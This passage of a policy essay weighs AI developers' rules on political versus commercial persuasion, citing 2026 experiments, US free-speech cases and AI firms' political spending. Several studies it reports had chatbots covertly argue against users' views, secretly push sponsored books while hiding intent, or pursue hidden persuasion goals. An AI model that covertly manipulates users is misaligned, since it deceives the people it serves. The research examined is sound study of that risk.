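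In the first two experiments, the AI models moved opinions by about 14 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest moved them by about 8, even though they had chosen the issues and done paid research in advance. Professional canvassers moved them by about 7. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, including a tool that showed what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by about one point, which could be chance.

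The AI models seemed to win by writing more. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. A model held to the debaters' speed and length did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate.

This gives some support to the distinction in OpenAI's rules between scripts for volunteers and campaign chatbots. A volunteer reading a ChatGPT script aloud still speaks at human speed, while a chatbot can answer every objection immediately and at length. But the result is little evidence for or against OpenAI's ban on mass emails, because nobody in the experiments simply received a message. Earlier research on tailored messages, which OpenAI also bans, has mostly found modest effects.

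When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from about 13 points to about 2. That is only partly reassuring for elections, because people may vote before the effect fades.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views while they used it for their own purposes. Registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used a chatbot the researchers had built, and after four weeks the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The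 other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

The eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the survey question on a monthly payment of $1,500 had been a ballot measure, the covert chatbot would have shifted the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, and the open one by an estimated 21.

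The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income and did so in about 3.4% of its conversations. Four in ten users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. Users who did encounter it didn't change their minds much either. They also rated the chatbot as more biased than the comparison group did, and were less willing to recommend it.

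Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a real company might do better than this if it trained a model to persuade instead of only giving it instructions. But they also paid people to use the chatbot at least ten times a week and chose an issue on which few people have firm opinions, which probably made persuasion easier. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that AI persuades very well once someone agrees to a long argument with it, but few voters seem likely to agree to argue with a campaign for fourteen minutes.

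### Whether AI sells as well as it campaigns

All this supports a stricter rule for politics only if AI is less persuasive at selling things, and the available experiments do not suggest that it is.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. Among people who talked to a chatbot told to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

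Warning people did not help much. When the researchers told participants that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, a drop that could be due to chance. When they instructed the chatbot to hide its intentions, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and only about one in seven participants noticed any bias.

The two results, 61% of book choices and 14 points on a policy scale, are not directly comparable. The book was free, the choice was trivial, and the participants had come to pick a book, whereas most voters already have opinions. A better comparison would test the same model on both kinds of persuasion.

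A Google DeepMind team came closer to this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India and gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in each conversation. Some participants discussed a public policy with it, while others discussed how to divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements to choose. People in the comparison groups read cards that favoured one side.

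Compared with the cards, the model was most effective on finance, less effective on public policy and least effective on health. Politics therefore fell between two subjects on which companies sell things. Akbulut and colleagues caution that part of the difference may be due to the health cards, which were unusually persuasive. Still, given these results, an argument for restricting campaign chatbots because of their persuasive power would also cover a chatbot that recommends investments.

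A defender of OpenAI's rule can still argue that the same persuasive power does more damage in an election than in a bookshop. That is a reasonable position, but it depends on the finality of votes rather than on any difference in persuasive power.

### Time to adapt

OpenAI says it has these limits because society needs time to adapt to AI. The company has published no test for when society has adapted, but recent experiments suggest some things it could measure.

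The case for limiting political persuasion depends partly on whether people discount what a persuasive model tells them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party made it 28% less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested brief warnings before a persuasive chat in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* and also concluded that warnings help.

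But distrust is a poor measure of adaptation. In the first of these experiments, ChatGPT argued against participants' mistaken beliefs, so those who distrusted it were more likely to keep those beliefs. A public that had adapted well would resist bad arguments without also rejecting good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign of that ability, since people in their experiments were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were wrong.

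People may also need some exposure to AI campaign messages to get used to them. They will get it whatever OpenAI does, since other developers allow such messages. Anthropic permitted ordinary campaign writing throughout the 2026 midterms, so OpenAI could study what happened before deciding whether to keep its own limits. OpenAI could also give its limits an expiry date, as legislators often do with temporary laws, so that someone would have to argue for renewing the limits.

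The argument has another gap, because shoppers are not obviously better than voters at noticing AI persuasion. In the e-book experiment, a large majority of the people the chatbot was steering did not notice.

### Neutrality between parties

A company that refuses to help any political campaign can't easily be accused of favoring one. This may be the most practical reason for a ban, because it matters to a business with customers in both parties. If ChatGPT wrote better letters for Democrats than for Republicans, or merely seemed to, OpenAI would face a scandal it could avoid by refusing both.

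A ban that applies to everyone can still affect candidates unequally. Sitting members of Congress are usually better known than their challengers, have paid staff, and can send official mail to constituents at public expense. A challenger with two volunteers therefore gains more from free AI copywriting. Gary Jacobson found in 1978 that campaign spending helped congressional challengers win votes more than it helped incumbents, though later studies disputed the size of the difference. By analogy, a limit on cheap campaigning would tend to protect incumbents.

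Lifting the ban might not favour underdogs either. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists, but that large companies, campaigns and governments could gain most if they get the best models first. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The case for neutrality is strongest where a company would have to choose between political messages, as when it sells limited advertising space. It is weaker for a writing tool, because one campaign's letters do not use up space that another campaign needs.

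### One rule against deception

AI developers could forbid deception on every subject instead of restricting messages by subject. This is straightforward for commercial messages because the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities already act against false advertising, and competitors can sue over it. A developer that forbids false product claims therefore adds little to what the law already requires of its customers.

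Political falsehood is different because US law protects much of it. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting to have won the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under a 2005 federal law. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, thought the proper answer to a lie is usually the truth, and that a government able to punish falsehood as such could compile an endless list of forbidden subjects. The ruling left laws against fraud, perjury and defamation in place.

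Courts have reached similar results on laws against election lies. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, wanted to put up billboards saying that an Ohio congressman, Steve Driehaus, had voted for taxpayer-funded abortion. Driehaus had voted for the Affordable Care Act, and the two sides disagreed about whether that law paid for abortions. Ohio made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make certain false statements about a candidate, and Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the group could challenge the Ohio law without waiting for a prosecution. Lower courts then struck down the law.

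The billboards never went up, because the company that owned the space refused them after Driehaus's lawyer threatened to sue. The group won in court only years after the election, so the company's refusal had already decided the matter. An AI developer with a broad rule on political truth might well act the same way and refuse political content to avoid the risk.

California tried to regulate election deepfakes in 2024, after Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her candidacy. One law restricted the distribution of deceptive altered content about candidates around elections, and another required large platforms to remove or label it. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez struck down both in August 2025. He found that the first violated the First Amendment and that the second conflicted with a federal law that shields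 platforms from liability for what their users post.

None of these rulings binds an AI developer, which can ban political falsehoods. But someone still has to decide what is false, which is the problem that worried the judges. If the developer decides, a company will be judging questions such as whether a health care law pays for abortions.

### Who is speaking and what is true

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by treating lies about who is speaking separately from disputed claims about policy. A reviewer can check whether a retired nurse who signs a letter exists, or whether one company runs twenty websites that appear independent, without having an opinion on gas heating. The same standard works for a restaurant that posts fake reviews and a party that invents voters. OpenAI's help page already forbids campaigns from creating fake endorsements, voter letters and comments.

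A ban on concealing one's identity can still go too far. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, and signed some of them "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for leaving off her name and address. The Supreme Court ruled for her in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), because people with unpopular opinions may have good reason to stay anonymous. If she had written the leaflet with Claude today, she might have broken Anthropic's rule against concealing who sponsors a message. A careful rule would distinguish withholding a name from inventing supporters, which is worse.

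Some political facts are also easy to check, such as the date of an election or the address of a polling station. A developer can forbid false statements about these without having to judge political disputes.

Claims about policy are harder, but a developer can control what its own model contributes. If a campaign asks for a letter about heating bills and the model makes up a statistic, the developer is partly responsible for the falsehood, and preventing it is ordinary quality control. If the campaign supplies its own contested figure, the developer has much less reason to step in. This distinction matters because readers are poor at catching errors. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and concluded that accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the models.

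### The companies' own political money

AI companies and their leaders also spend money on elections, so any judgment they make about political speech involves a conflict of interest.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from OpenAI investors (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). By April 2026 it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million (Yildirim, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, 2026). *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that, after a backlash, he told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give the second half. He also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports President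 Trump (Everything-PR, *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations*, 2026).

Public First, a network that supports stricter regulation, is on the other side. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, on the condition that the group not use the money to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Public First Action has ties to three super PACs that back candidates (Axios, 2026). The condition covers only Anthropic's money, and a gift that pays for public education may free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic also has a conventional political action committee, which gives employees' voluntary contributions to candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

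The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the groups favouring regulation had outspent their opponents, by nearly $28 million to $22 million. The spending was not obviously successful. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in the general election lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money that crypto and AI groups spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

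Nothing public suggests that either company has bent its usage policy to suit these interests, but the rules put both in an uncomfortable position. OpenAI's policy would prevent a volunteer for a candidate who wants to regulate AI from using ChatGPT to write a mass email. The same rule applies to a super PAC with OpenAI's president among its founding donors, but it would hardly affect the super PAC, which could afford to pay writers.

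Anthropic has a version of this problem because its policy forbids misleading claims about public policies while the company campaigns for AI regulation. If a trade group used Claude to write that a safety bill would destroy 100,000 jobs, Anthropic would be deciding whether an argument against its own position was misleading. OpenAI's flat ban on campaigning leaves it fewer such decisions to make, although its ban on lobbying reduces that advantage because it doesn't define the term.

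Hackenburg and colleagues raise a larger version of this concern. Even if every campaign had the same access to persuasive AI, suppliers could influence the result by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Clear rules that apply regardless of viewpoint would make such influence easier to detect, because outsiders could send matching requests from both sides and compare the answers.

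### The six messages

If a developer replaced its rules on particular subjects with a narrower rule against deception, users could not lie about who is speaking, what a product does or how to vote, and the model would not invent facts. Users could otherwise argue as they liked.

If the heat-pump maker had evidence that its pumps cut bills by a third, it could have as many copies of "Order today" (Message 1) as it wanted. The gas utility would also need evidence for "Our pipes are the safest in the country" (Message 3), because it is describing its own service. The developer wouldn't have to decide whether either message was political.

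"Tell your senator to keep the heat-pump tax credit" (Message 2) would be acceptable as long as the heat-pump maker didn't invent homeowners to sign it. If the company left its name off, the developer would face the same question about anonymous speech as in McIntyre's case, except that the speaker would be a company instead of a parent.

The charity's "Gas heating makes children ill" (Message 4) is a harder case. It is a scientific claim, so evidence can help settle it, but people who agree on the evidence may still disagree about how strongly to state it. The model could tell the charity what the research supports and then write the message.

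Message 5, "Senator Marsh voted to keep gas heating. Call her and ask why", resembles the billboard about Driehaus. The model can look up the vote, but if it was on a large budget bill, the developer would do better to let Marsh and her critics argue over whether it counts as a vote to keep gas heating.

The campaign could send "Vote Marsh out" (Message 6) in 5,000 versions under its own name. The main risk would be false details. If the model wrote a different argument for each reader and got one in a hundred wrong, fifty voters would receive a false claim that the campaign had never seen.
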